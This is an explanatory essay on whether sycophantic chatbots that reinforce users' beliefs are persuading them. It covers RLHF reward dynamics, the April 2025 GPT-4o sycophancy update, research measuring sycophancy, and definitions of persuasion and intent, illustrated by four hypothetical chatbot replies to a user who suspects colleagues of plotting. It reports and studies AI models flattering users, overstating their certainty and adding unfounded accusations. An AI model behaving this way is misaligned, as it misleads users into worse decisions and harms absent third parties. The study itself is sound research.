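# Sycophantic Validation and Persuasion: Whether a Chatbot That Reinforces a User's Beliefs Is Persuading Them

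## Sycophantic validation and the case in dispute

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it agrees with, praises or defers to a user beyond what the facts warrant. Sycophantic validation is the kind of sycophancy in which a user states a belief they already hold and the chatbot affirms it, often with more confidence than the user expressed. Whether this amounts to persuasion is open to dispute, because the user ends the conversation with the same belief as before, though perhaps surer of it.

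### How ratings become a reward for agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy starts with training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains its models. OpenAI first tunes a model that has already learned from general text on example responses written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, and whether users like the response.

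Many of these signals go back to human judgment. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Nobody can rate every response that a model writes during training, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers response y to response y′ at

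1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

If raters lean towards responses that agree with them, agreeing responses get higher scores, and training then pushes the chatbot towards those scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this push makes a model endorse more false beliefs. They assume that training maximises reward minus a penalty for straying from the original model, with a number β for how hard it pushes. The best solution multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales. Take a prompt that carries a false belief, and let p be the share of the original model's responses that endorse it. Training changes that share by

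p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over endorsing responses, m₀ is the same average over the others, and Z is the average over all of them. Agreement with the false belief therefore rises exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. For a weak push this comes down to whether endorsing responses earn a higher reward on average. Under a strong push, a few endorsing responses with very high scores can tip the balance even if corrections score better on average.

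Estimates of how strongly raters favour agreement have come down. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed comparisons that the AI developer Anthropic had collected for training, testing how well 23 features of the responses predicted raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to choose a response. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments on interpersonal conflicts with a total of 1,604 people. Participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more.

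Neither result separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two in three datasets of human comparisons between responses. An automated grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The two responses most often tied on agreement. When they differed, the paper's figures imply that raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two of the datasets and 52% in the third. The preference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. On invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, preferred responses leaned towards agreement by 23.4 percentage points among users voting on the open platform Chatbot Arena, but against it by 2.3 points among annotators recruited across five countries.

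Training can turn a modest preference among raters into a sizeable change in a model's responses. Suppose a model endorses a certain false belief in 40% of its responses, and raters prefer endorsement to correction 59% of the time. (That figure covers valid and invalid claims together, so it only gives the example a plausible size.) If all endorsing responses share one score and all corrections another, the gap between the scores is about 0.36. With β at 1, the share of endorsing responses rises from 40% to 49%; with β at 3, it reaches 67%. If the model had endorsed the belief only 1% of the time to begin with, the share would reach only about 3% even with β at 3, because the factor p(1 − p) is then tiny. The shift is largest where the model's responses were fairly evenly split before training, as they often will be when a chatbot is given one side of a quarrel at work.

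Inappropriate agreement can also come from sources other than human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against grading criteria that another AI model had written to reward values such as supportiveness and empathy. Inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher than after training with criteria that played those values down. Without any further training, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models.

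### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a public product followed a change to the reward signals used to train GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April 2025. The company wrote on 2 May that the new version aimed to please users through flattery and also by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

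The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably contributed to the shift. The assessment did not isolate the effect of any one change. OpenAI's first statement on the rollback had given a simpler explanation, that the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

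The release process had not caught the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because the numbers were positive. The users' approval was poor evidence that the model was behaving well, since the model had learned, in part, to win approval.

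In January, when only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Some business and education customers kept it until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers can still use two versions through OpenAI's programming interface, but the company plans to shut them down on 14 January 2027.

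### What researchers count as sycophancy

OpenAI's account used "sycophancy" for flattery, for agreement with a user's doubts and for encouragement to act on impulse. Researchers use the word just as loosely. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers on the subject and sorted the behaviours they found into eight categories. A response can favour the user's position (a claim or an opinion) or the user as a person (their traits or their emotions), and it can do any of these explicitly or implicitly. The table shows how many of the papers covered each category; a paper can appear in several.

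| | Verifiable position | Subjective position | Traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Gives up a correct answer for the user's error (44) | Adopts or validates the user's opinion (30) | Praises the user's ability, character or work (12) | Endorses the user's feelings, warranted or not (11) |
| Implicit | Carries on without correcting a false premise (11) | Selects or frames evidence to suit the user's leaning (16) | Defers to the user or lowers the standard (1) | Holds back feedback that might cause discomfort (5) |

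The differences matter for measurement. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which looks at advice and personal matters.

Ye and colleagues then asked 106 researchers, all with at least one publication on sycophancy or a related topic, to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of these researchers, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, and 88.7% agreed that RLHF or similar training is its primary cause. The survey came out some months before Bhattacharjee and colleagues' weaker estimates. The researchers agreed much less on how to rate the behaviours. Agreement between individual raters was 0.18 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging the ratings of all 106 still gave a stable ranking,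 in which the most sycophantic behaviour, at 2.13, was dropping a correct answer for an incorrect one after the user pushes back.

Experts counted behaviour that favours a user's position as sycophantic whether it was explicit (1.13 on average) or implicit (1.20). They reliably recognised behaviour towards the user as a person as sycophantic only when it was explicit, such as unwarranted praise. Implicit behaviour of this type, such as a deferential tone, averaged 0.14, which is close to neutral.

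Sycophantic validation favours a position, and the experts were most willing to apply the word "persuasion" to behaviour that does so. One of the 24 items is similar, describing a model whose confidence mirrors the user's certainty regardless of the evidence. It scored 1.40, though the ratings varied widely. But mirroring only matches the user's certainty, and no item described a chatbot that exceeds it or adds an accusation of its own.

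These definitions matter to the dispute about persuasion in two ways. First, a sycophant in ordinary English flatters the powerful for personal gain, but Ye and colleagues drop the motive and treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs. A response can therefore be sycophantic whether or not anything aimed to influence the user. Second, Bhattacharjee and colleagues count a response as sycophantic only if the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance, so agreement alone is not sycophancy. For example, a chatbot can tell a frightened user that exclusion at work is painful without endorsing any theory about who is behind it.

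### Position, extremity and certainty

Splitting a belief into parts that can change separately helps show what validation might do to a user. Position is the side of a question a person takes, extremity is how far to that side they stand, and certainty is how sure they are.

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism has not gone far enough (0) or has gone too far (10). Most of them answered before and after a spoken conversation with GPT-4o. A respondent might answer 7 and be 60% sure that this is about right. If she moves to 3 and is still 60% sure, only her position has changed, since both answers are two points from the middle. If she moves from 7 to 9 and is still 60% sure, only her extremity has changed. If she stays at 7 but becomes 90% sure, only her certainty has changed. The 0–10 scale would not detect this last change,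 so a study would have to measure certainty separately. The second and third changes are cases of belief amplification, an increase in extremity or certainty without a change of side.

Many beliefs that people bring to a chatbot are about matters of fact, and position, certainty and extremity apply to these a little differently. If someone thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true, a rise to 95% is a gain in certainty, while a fall to 30% is a change of position from "true" to "false". Extremity depends on the content of the claim. For example, a person can remain 70% sure that something is going on at the office but go from picturing two resentful colleagues to imagining a coordinated campaign.

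### The four replies

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their colleagues are trying to get them fired. The user is 70% sure, based on being left out of two meetings and getting a curt email from their manager. The chatbot knows nothing else about the office, and neither the user nor the developer has instructed it to change the user's mind. Here are four replies it might give.

- **Reply 1** restates the belief at about the user's own strength: it sounds as though your colleagues are probably trying to get you dismissed.
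- **Reply 2** restates it as near certain: your colleagues are trying to get you dismissed, and there is hardly any doubt about it.
- **Reply 3** adds reasons that the user had not given. People who want a colleague gone, it explains, often begin by keeping them out of meetings, so that they later seem to have contributed little.
- **Reply 4** adds a claim that the user had not made. It names a friend, whom the user had mentioned only as someone they eat lunch with, and suggests that the friend is involved.

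All four replies side with the user, and none mentions that a forgotten invitation or a busy manager would explain the same events. They differ in what they add. Reply 2 adds confidence but no information. Reply 3 gives reasons for a conclusion the user had already reached, while Reply 4 makes an accusation about something on which the user had no view.

Existing ways of coding conversations capture only some of this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader rates responses on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Replies 2, 3 and 4 would all score at or near the top, because the scale measures how much a response agrees, not what it adds. Frantzi and colleagues code validation separately from evidence, meaning facts, examples or talking points that the user had not mentioned. Their scheme would distinguish Reply 3 from Reply 2, but it could group Reply 4 with Reply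 3, because the accusation against the friend could also count as a new talking point.

Accounts of persuasion differ on whether strengthening a belief is enough and whether the persuader must aim at the result, so they differ on which of these replies, if any, persuade the user. Anyone who wants to limit AI persuasion has to settle both points, because they determine which conversations the limit covers. If only a change of side counts, a chatbot could raise many users' confidence in beliefs like this one from 70% to 95% without coming under the limit. If every gain in confidence counts, the limit also covers a chatbot that gives good reasons to a user who was already right. The choice also affects testing, because an evaluator who instructs a model to change people's minds learns little about the replies it gives without that instruction. Many people could be affected, since OpenAI said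 ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when it withdrew the GPT-4o update.

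## The view that strengthening a belief is persuasion

On the broadest view, a message persuades someone whenever it makes them hold a belief more strongly, even one they already held. This definition is much older than chatbots and appears in public speaking textbooks and treatises on rhetoric, largely because speakers so often address people who already agree with them.

### Definitions that include reinforcement

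Stephen Lucas, who wrote a widely used American textbook on public speaking, defines persuasion as "the process of creating, reinforcing, or changing people's beliefs or actions". Oklahoma State University's *A Definition of Persuasion* maps this definition onto a scale from −3, strong opposition to a claim, to +3, agreement strong enough to alter how a person lives. Creating a belief moves a listener up from 0, and changing one moves them from the negative side to the positive. Reinforcing a belief moves them from +1 towards +3, and any movement towards +3 counts as a success for the speaker. The example is the claim that human activity is the main cause of climate change, which a listener at +1 thinks is probably true but of no personal concern. A listener at +3 cycles to work and campaigns for new policies.

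The scale combines changes that are worth distinguishing. A listener might move from +1 to +3 by becoming surer of the claim, or by coming to see that the problem affects them while remaining exactly as sure as before. Reinforcement in the textbook sense therefore includes more than gains in certainty.

Other communication scholars also count reinforcement as persuasion. LibreTexts' *Persuasion, Defined* quotes Robert Gass and John Seiter, whose definition of persuasion includes "creating, reinforcing, modifying, or extinguishing" beliefs, attitudes, intentions, motivations and behaviours. Gerald Miller, in the 1980 chapter "On Being Persuaded", divided persuasion into shaping, reinforcing and changing responses. Shaping applies where a person has no settled response yet. CommGAP's *Persuasion*, a brief from a World Bank programme on communication and governance, uses the same division.

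Miller's idea of reinforcement also covers making a conviction harder to dislodge, which a measure of certainty can miss. Suppose the user is 70% sure of their suspicion about their colleagues both before and after talking to the chatbot. The next day a colleague explains that the missing invitations were a mistake. Without the chatbot conversation, this explanation would have lowered the user's certainty to 40%, but because of the conversation it falls only to 60%. The chatbot has strengthened the belief, although a survey at the end of the conversation would have shown no change.

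The fullest support from the study of rhetoric comes from Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca's 1958 treatise on argumentation. ICAR's *Persuasion*, an encyclopedia entry from a French linguistics laboratory, quotes their statement that argumentation aims to "induce or increase the mind's adherence to the theses presented for its assent". On their account, adherence comes in degrees, and an effective argument strengthens it until the listener acts, or is at least willing to act when the moment arrives. They therefore considered ceremonial speeches central to argumentation, though earlier writers had often treated them as display. A funeral oration or a speech on a national holiday praises values that nobody present disputes, but in Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's view, it makes people readier to act on those values later by strengthening their attachment to them. Jean-Marie Domenach's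 1950 definition of propaganda likewise includes organised efforts to confirm opinions as well as to create or change them.

Some of these definitions also require intent. The CommGAP brief covers only messages that someone intends to have such an effect, whereas Lucas's wording does not mention intent. A person can accept that persuasion includes reinforcement without deciding whether it requires intent.

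### How a gain in confidence changes what someone does

The main argument for including reinforcement is that people's actions often depend on how sure they are. Suppose the user is thinking about filing a formal complaint. Let B be what they gain by filing if their colleagues really are trying to get them fired, and C what they lose by filing if the colleagues are not, both compared with doing nothing. If p is the user's confidence, filing looks worthwhile when

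pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C).

A user who would file only above 90% confidence is treating C as nine times B, which is plausible because a false accusation can badly damage working relationships. If B is 1, filing at 70% confidence has an expected value of 0.7 − 2.7 = −2, so the user does not file. If the user's confidence in the same belief about their colleagues rises to 95%, the expected value is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, and the user files.

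If the chatbot gave the user no new evidence, and 70% was the right level of confidence to begin with, the complaint is still worth −2 on average. By their own weighing of the stakes, the user made a bad bet because of what the chatbot told them.

A change of side can matter much less. If the chatbot had talked the user down from 55% to 45%, they would have gone from thinking the plot likely to thinking it unlikely, but would not have filed a complaint at either level of confidence. A definition of persuasion limited to changes of side would include this conversation and exclude the one that ended in a complaint.

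The same holds across many users. Suppose 1,000 people's confidence in such a suspicion is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, so 200 are above the 90% threshold. If a chatbot adds five points to each person's confidence, up to the maximum, the number above the threshold rises to 300. A hundred more people now file complaints, but a study that counted conversions would record none.

Lumen Learning's *Persuasion* defines persuasion as an attempt to get someone to behave in a manner, or embrace a point of view, that they "would not have done otherwise". This suggests that the chatbot persuades only the users who cross the threshold, since the complaint fits the definition but the belief about the colleagues, which the user already held, does not. But confidence can build up over several conversations. If one conversation takes the user from 70% to 80% and the next from 80% to 92%, only the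 second leads to a complaint, yet it would not have done so without the first. It seems arbitrary to call only the second one persuasion when the chatbot did the same thing in both.

A campaign rally is a human parallel. Everyone in the hall may already prefer the candidate, but the speaker wants them to vote, give money and knock on doors. In a two-candidate race, a supporter who would otherwise have stayed home adds one vote to the candidate's margin, while an opponent who would have voted anyway and switches sides adds two. Getting two such supporters to vote therefore helps as much as converting one opponent, and the supporters may be easier to find. Campaigns that work on turnout are trying to influence the election just as much as campaigns that try to win over undecided voters.

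The parallel is imperfect in two respects. First, the speaker at a rally asks for votes, whereas Reply 2 only tells the user that their colleagues are almost certainly trying to get them dismissed and never mentions a complaint. We can persuade someone *that* something is so or persuade them *to* do something, and the speaker clearly does the latter. The chatbot affects what the user does only through what the user believes. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca think argument normally leads to action in this way, so the difference would matter little to them.

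The other difference is that the user brought the belief, whereas speech textbooks assume that the speaker brings the proposition and some of the audience already agree with it. But a politician can learn from polls what a crowd thinks and repeat it more forcefully, and the crowd leaves more certain even though the idea began with them. The idea's origin does raise the question of what the speaker wants, and a chatbot may have nothing that corresponds to a politician's desire for votes.

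### Burke on flattery

In *A Rhetoric of Motives* (1950), the American critic Kenneth Burke takes up an old remark that it is easy to praise Athenians among Athenians, and suggests that such praise may be the simplest form of persuasion. He argues that a speaker persuades a listener only by managing to "talk his language" (quoted by ICAR), where language includes gesture, attitude and ideas. Burke calls this identification, meaning that the speaker shows the listener that the two of them are alike. Flattery is only one kind of persuasion, but Burke thinks it can serve as the model for all persuasion if we widen the word "flattery" to cover every way of showing this likeness.

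In *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues studied 38 American students who used a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then had two models answer requests for personal advice, with and without each student's conversation history, and used an automated judge to decide whether the answers were overly agreeable. With the history, 71% of Claude 4 Sonnet's answers were overly agreeable, 12 percentage points more than without it. GPT-4.1-Mini's share rose by only two points, from 89%. The researchers also asked the students how closely the models' explanations of political topics reflected their own perspective. A model can mirror a user's perspective without expressing agreement, for example by describing a news story from a liberal viewpoint. Such mirroring increased only where the model could infer the student's views accurately.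 The results show that chatbots can become more agreeable and mirror users more closely when they have a history of past conversations. They don't show whether this persuades users, because the study did not test whether the students became surer of their beliefs.

Burke also supports the broad view less clearly than he first appears to. He says that a speaker who wants to change an audience's opinion on one matter has to yield to its opinions on others, which serve as the fulcrum for moving the first. This describes Reply 4 well, since the chatbot is more likely to be believed about the friend after agreeing about the colleagues. But it is a poor description of Reply 1, where the chatbot yields on everything and has no opinion left to change. ICAR notes the same difficulty in the classical advice that speakers should adapt to their audience, because it is hard to tell who is persuading whom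 once the speaker has adapted completely.

Burke also distinguished persuasion from identification. He associated persuasion with deliberate design and thought identification could work partly without anyone's awareness. A reader of Burke could therefore hold that a chatbot that mirrors its user produces identification but not persuasion. His work gives good grounds for thinking that flattery helps people persuade, but weaker grounds for thinking that strengthening a belief is itself persuasion.

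### Whether the definition is too broad

This broad definition includes much that nobody would want to prevent. A patient who is 70% sure that a mole is harmless sees a dermatologist and leaves 99% sure, and correct. A friend tells a nervous student, who half believes she can pass an exam, that she certainly can. Therapists also strengthen convictions as part of their work. In *What Makes People Change*, Rollnick describes motivational interviewing, the counselling method he helped to create, as strengthening a person's own motivation and commitment to change. He contrasts it with trying to persuade people to give up harmful habits, which can make change less likely, but the broad definition counts both as persuasion.

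Defenders of the definition can accept all of these cases, because calling something persuasion does not imply that it is wrong. Penny Powers, whom LibreTexts quotes, sets out separate conditions for ethical persuasion. The argument must be true, honest, logical and complete, it must present other real choices, and the sender must gain nothing from the result. The receiver must understand the argument and be free to decide. All four replies to the worried user are incomplete, because none offers an innocent explanation. The dermatologist can give a much more complete argument. A broad definition can therefore count both the chatbot and the doctor as persuading, while Powers's conditions provide a way to distinguish them morally.

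Rollnick's contrast also looks smaller on inspection, because both of the approaches he compares influence the client. He warns counsellors against supplying reasons for change when they could draw out reasons the client already has. Motivational interviewing uses something like Reply 1, since counsellors restate what clients tell them. But they choose which statements to restate and favour those that lean towards change, so repetition can steer a conversation without adding a claim. This differs from the chatbot's reply partly because it strengthens a client's wish to stop drinking rather than a suspicion about people who are not there to answer it.

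A related objection is that the word "persuasion" stops being useful once it covers so much. Critics of Burke, who found rhetoric in nearly all language, argued that if everything is rhetorical, then perhaps nothing is. McCarron, in *The McCarron Lectures*, replies that boundaries between fields are often a matter of convention, and that a scholar can look for the persuasive properties of any piece of language without classifying only some texts as persuasive. McCarron adds that Burke never thought persuasion was always good, and that Burke published an influential analysis of Hitler's rhetoric in 1939. The broad definition does exclude some things. A reply that leaves the user's belief exactly as it was is not persuasion. Nor is a locked meeting-room door, because it is not a message, though it may well raise the user's suspicions.

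The worry about breadth is nearly two thousand years old. The Roman teacher Quintilian objected to defining rhetoric as the power to persuade because money, rank and a pitiable appearance also persuade people, and because flatterers and seducers persuade by speaking. He concluded that rhetoric needed a different definition, but he still counted flattery as persuasion.

These replies answer the objection that the definition condemns harmless conduct well, but they are less successful against the objection that it blurs a distinction people rely on. Most of us would say the dermatologist informed the patient, and would find "persuaded" odd unless the patient had resisted. Definitions that require an aim to influence, such as Daniel O'Keefe's, come closer to ordinary usage here. Anyone writing a rule based on the broad definition would also have to specify which kinds of strengthening it restricts.

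### When repetition changes nothing

If Reply 1 leaves the user at 70% and no more resistant to correction, it has not reinforced the belief. An Oklahoma State University textbook makes a similar point about speeches. It says that telling college students that college is a good idea wastes everyone's time, because they have already made that decision, and that such a speech "is not persuasive". This is consistent with counting reinforcement as persuasion, because an audience that already agrees completely cannot agree any more strongly. A user who is 70% sure can become more sure, and whether repetition has that effect is an empirical question.

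In *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* (1955), William Verplanck reported that people stated opinions more often in conversation when experimenters agreed with those opinions or paraphrased them. This doesn't show that people became surer of their opinions. A user could come back to a suspicion ten times in an evening and still think it 70% likely. The finding is also shaky, because when Nathan Azrin and colleagues tried the method again in 1961, the results depended on what the student experimenters expected to find.

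Even when repetition strengthens a belief, the effect may be hard to show. ICAR suggests looking for persuasion in what people say afterwards, since people who have come to share a speaker's view tend to repeat the speaker's arguments and adopt the speaker's assumptions. If the user writes in the complaint that plotters keep their target out of meetings to make that person look idle, the explanation probably came from Reply 3. Reply 1 would leave no such trace because it repeated the user's own words. To detect its effect, a researcher would have to compare users who received it with similar users who did not.

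### The verdict on the four replies

Reply 1 persuades the user only if it has an effect, however sycophantic it is. If hearing the suspicion from the chatbot too raises their confidence from 70% to 75%, or makes them less willing to accept an innocent explanation later, the chatbot has persuaded them a little.

Reply 2 sets this view apart from its rivals. It contains no reasons or new claims, so if the user moves towards 95%, only the chatbot's show of confidence can have moved them. On this view, that counts fully as persuasion, even though the user already held the belief.

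Reply 3 counts as persuasion on the same terms. An explanation of how plotters behave persuades the user if it makes them surer, whether or not it is a good reason to be surer. A chatbot that offered sound evidence for a true suspicion would also be persuading the user.

Reply 4 hardly needs the broad definition to count as persuasion. The user had no view about the friend, so if they come to suspect the friend, the chatbot has created a belief in Lucas's terms, or shaped a response in Miller's. If the user dismisses the accusation but still comes away surer that a plot exists, the chatbot has persuaded them about the plot but not about the friend.

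## The view that persuasion requires an aim to influence

Many communication scholars use "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean intentional influence. On this view, a chatbot that leaves a user surer of a suspicion has influenced them, but it has persuaded them only if it replied in order to make them surer. Michael Miller and Timothy Levine's *Persuasion* defines social influence as creating, changing or reinforcing what another person thinks, feels or does, and treats persuasion as the special case that involves an intentional act of communication. Strengthening a belief still counts as influence, so the disagreement with the broad view is about whether persuasion also requires intent.

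### O'Keefe's clear cases

The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe looks at examples that nearly everyone would call persuasion and picks out what they have in common. He avoids a strict definition because any definition leaves borderline cases that people can argue about. Worthington's *What is Persuasion?* lists the five features O'Keefe finds: an attempt to influence someone succeeds, the persuader intends to influence that person, the person has some freedom to choose, the influence works through communication, and the person's mental state changes, whether or not their behaviour does.

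The worried user's chatbot meets the conditions of freedom, communication and a changed mental state with little difficulty. All four replies are messages, and the user is free to ignore them. In Worthington's borderline case, a student lends out a textbook because a roommate has threatened eviction, but none of the chatbot's replies contains a threat. A rise in confidence from 70% to 95% is a change in mental state, although persuasion research has traditionally measured attitudes. O'Keefe does not require people to change sides, so his account allows for persuasion that only strengthens a belief.

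Reply 2 can have an effect that nobody was trying to produce, but it can succeed only if there was an attempt, so the doubt is about intent. If someone says "I persuaded Casey to take the course", we assume they meant to unless they add "accidentally". In the running example, nobody told the chatbot to change the user's mind, and a general tendency to agree is enough to explain at least the first reply.

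Richard Perloff includes the aim to influence in his definition of persuasion. In the definition, as given in LibreTexts' *Understanding Persuasion*, communicators use symbolic messages to "try to convince other people" to think or act differently, and the audience remains free to choose. Perloff does not require success. If a chatbot tried and failed to strengthen the user's suspicion, Perloff would call this persuasion, while O'Keefe would call it an attempt to persuade. A chatbot that strengthened the suspicion without trying would fall outside Perloff's definition and would not be one of O'Keefe's clear cases.

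Jeremy Rose's textbook *Communication in Practice* (2025) gives a reason for requiring intent. A student walking through a lounge sees someone asleep on a couch and decides to take a nap. Rose asks what wouldn't count as persuasion if the sleeper had persuaded the student. Someone who thinks persuasion doesn't require intent can answer that the sleeper sent no message. An overheard remark is harder to dismiss. If a train passenger tells a friend that a restaurant made her ill, and a stranger in the next seat cancels a booking there, her words have changed what the stranger thought, but it would be odd to say that she persuaded the stranger to cancel.

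An aim also makes a persuader's behaviour more predictable. A salesperson who wants a sale will try another argument if the first one fails, and will push every customer towards the same purchase. Suppose that half of a group of users give a claim a 70% chance of being true, and the other half give it 30%. A persuader who adds ten points to everyone's belief in the claim raises the average from 50% to 60%. A chatbot that makes everyone ten points surer of their own view leaves the average at 50% but moves the two halves apart, to 80% and 20%. Each user moves ten points in both cases, but only the persuader moves the whole group towards a chosen belief.

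### Reversing the user's belief

One way to look for an aim is to see how the chatbot responds to a user with the opposite belief. Suppose the user had mentioned the same two meetings and the same curt email, but was 70% sure that their colleagues were *not* trying to get them fired. A persuader who wanted the user to suspect the colleagues would still argue that there was a plot. A sycophant that gave Reply 2 to the original user would follow this user's belief instead, and say there is hardly any doubt that the colleagues mean no harm.

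The Greek writer Plutarch recommended this test around 1,900 years ago in *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur*, an essay on how to tell a flatterer from a friend, which Frank Cole Babbitt translated in 1927. In the chapters available from the online library Perseus, Plutarch advises us to pretend to change our minds. The flatterer will say he took a dislike to an acquaintance long ago if we criticise the man, then share our pleasure if we later praise him. Plutarch compares the flatterer to a mirror that only catches the images of other people's feelings.

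Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turned the idea into a measurement for language models. They added a remark to each question that favoured or opposed a particular answer, such as "I think maybe it's A", and kept everything else the same, since a model that changes its answer because of new evidence is behaving reasonably. Let P₊ be the share of questions on which the model gives that answer when the remark favours it, and P₋ the share when the remark opposes it. The score is

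S = log₁₀[(P₊ + τ) / (P₋ + τ)],

where τ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. A model that ignores the remarks scores 0. One that gives the answer ten times as often when the remark favours it scores about 1.

Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on 500 items from each of three datasets. On moral disputes from Reddit, every model leaned towards the user's suggestion, with averages from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. These correspond to giving an answer about 1.3 and 3.3 times as often when the user's remark favours it. On contested yes-or-no questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned slightly against the user, with an average just below zero. Mistral's highest score, 5.97, came when it had to choose the better of two responses and the user confidently told it which to pick. With τ at one millionth, that score requires the model to have picked the first response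 about 93% of the time when the remark favoured it and never when the remark opposed it. Mirroring therefore ranges from a slight shift in otherwise stable answers to an almost complete reversal.

A chatbot can express the same position to every user without aiming to convince them. If it tells every user the Earth is round, it may only be answering the question. Frantzi and colleagues told GPT-4o to maintain a position on feminism in some conversations but did not tell it to persuade anyone, and participants' opinions still moved towards that position. A chatbot that adapts its position to each user's beliefs can still have an aim. A flatterer, for example, might aim to make each person surer of whatever they already think. This goal is the same for every user even when it strengthens opposite beliefs, so reversing a user's belief would not reveal it.

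### Whether the stronger belief is a side effect

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a way that can pick out a flatterer with this goal. On their definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it guaranteed the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the money were coming anyway, Bob would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If something else were going to destroy the car anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so the loss of the car was a side effect, although he knew it would happen.

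Let U measure how well things turn out by the agent's own standards. In the simplest case, the agent intended outcome o with action a if, for some alternative a′,

expected U from a ≤ expected U from a′ with o guaranteed.

For the chatbot, a is Reply 2, o is the user's higher confidence, and a′ is a balanced reply that mentions forgotten invitations and busy managers. We then ask whether the chatbot would still agree with the user if agreeing could not affect the user's confidence. If it would, the higher confidence is a side effect.

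Whether the chatbot intends to strengthen the user's belief depends on what it gains by agreeing. Suppose we can describe it as choosing replies to score points, and it gets 10 for pleasing the user and none for making them surer. Reply 2 scores 10 and the balanced reply scores 0. If the user were guaranteed to become surer whichever reply the chatbot gave, the balanced reply would still score 0 and the chatbot would still prefer to agree, so the stronger belief is a side effect. If all 10 points come from making the user surer, the same guarantee would raise the balanced reply's score to 10. The chatbot would then have no reason to prefer agreeing, which shows that it intended the stronger belief.

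If a chatbot gets 6 points for pleasing the user and 4 for making them more confident, guaranteeing either outcome alone would not make the balanced reply as good as Reply 2, but guaranteeing both would. Ward and colleagues' fuller definition then counts both outcomes as intended, as it does for a donor who gives to charity for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. A chatbot can therefore intend to strengthen a belief even if its main aim is to please.

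Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to something the agent values. A reward model scores only the text of a reply, so the score doesn't depend on how the reply affects a user's confidence. Feedback from a thumbs-up button can depend on that effect, because a user who has become surer may be more likely to press it. But a trained model does not necessarily pursue the score used to train it, and some accounts accept the training itself in place of an aim.

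Because researchers cannot easily examine what a language model values, Ward and colleagues also look for intention in behaviour. They make an outcome certain in advance and see whether the model acts differently. In one demonstration, they instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but if the user suggested an apple, it steered them back towards the banana. We would expect a persuader to behave this way, keeping the same goal and stopping once the user reaches it.

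A similar test for sycophancy would be to tell the chatbot that the user's confidence won't change, then check whether it still agrees. The wording would need care, because it could affect the answer in other ways. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what the instructions were for, so the refusal doesn't show that it had intended to teach the user. Saying "I'm already certain" would cause a similar problem, because Bhalla and Gligorić found that models generally agree more when users sound surer. It would be better for the user to mention that talking to chatbots never seems to change their opinions, without saying how sure they are.

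Ward and colleagues did not try this with flattery. They caution that language models may not fit their definition well, because it assumes an agent that works from a causal model of its surroundings and adapts reliably when those surroundings change.

The aim could also belong to the developer. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the definition to system design, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the design. A company that built a chatbot to make people surer of their beliefs would meet this standard, but a company that built one to be likeable would not, unless the extra certainty was also part of its plans. By OpenAI's own account, the GPT-4o update fits the second description.

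### Users who persuade themselves

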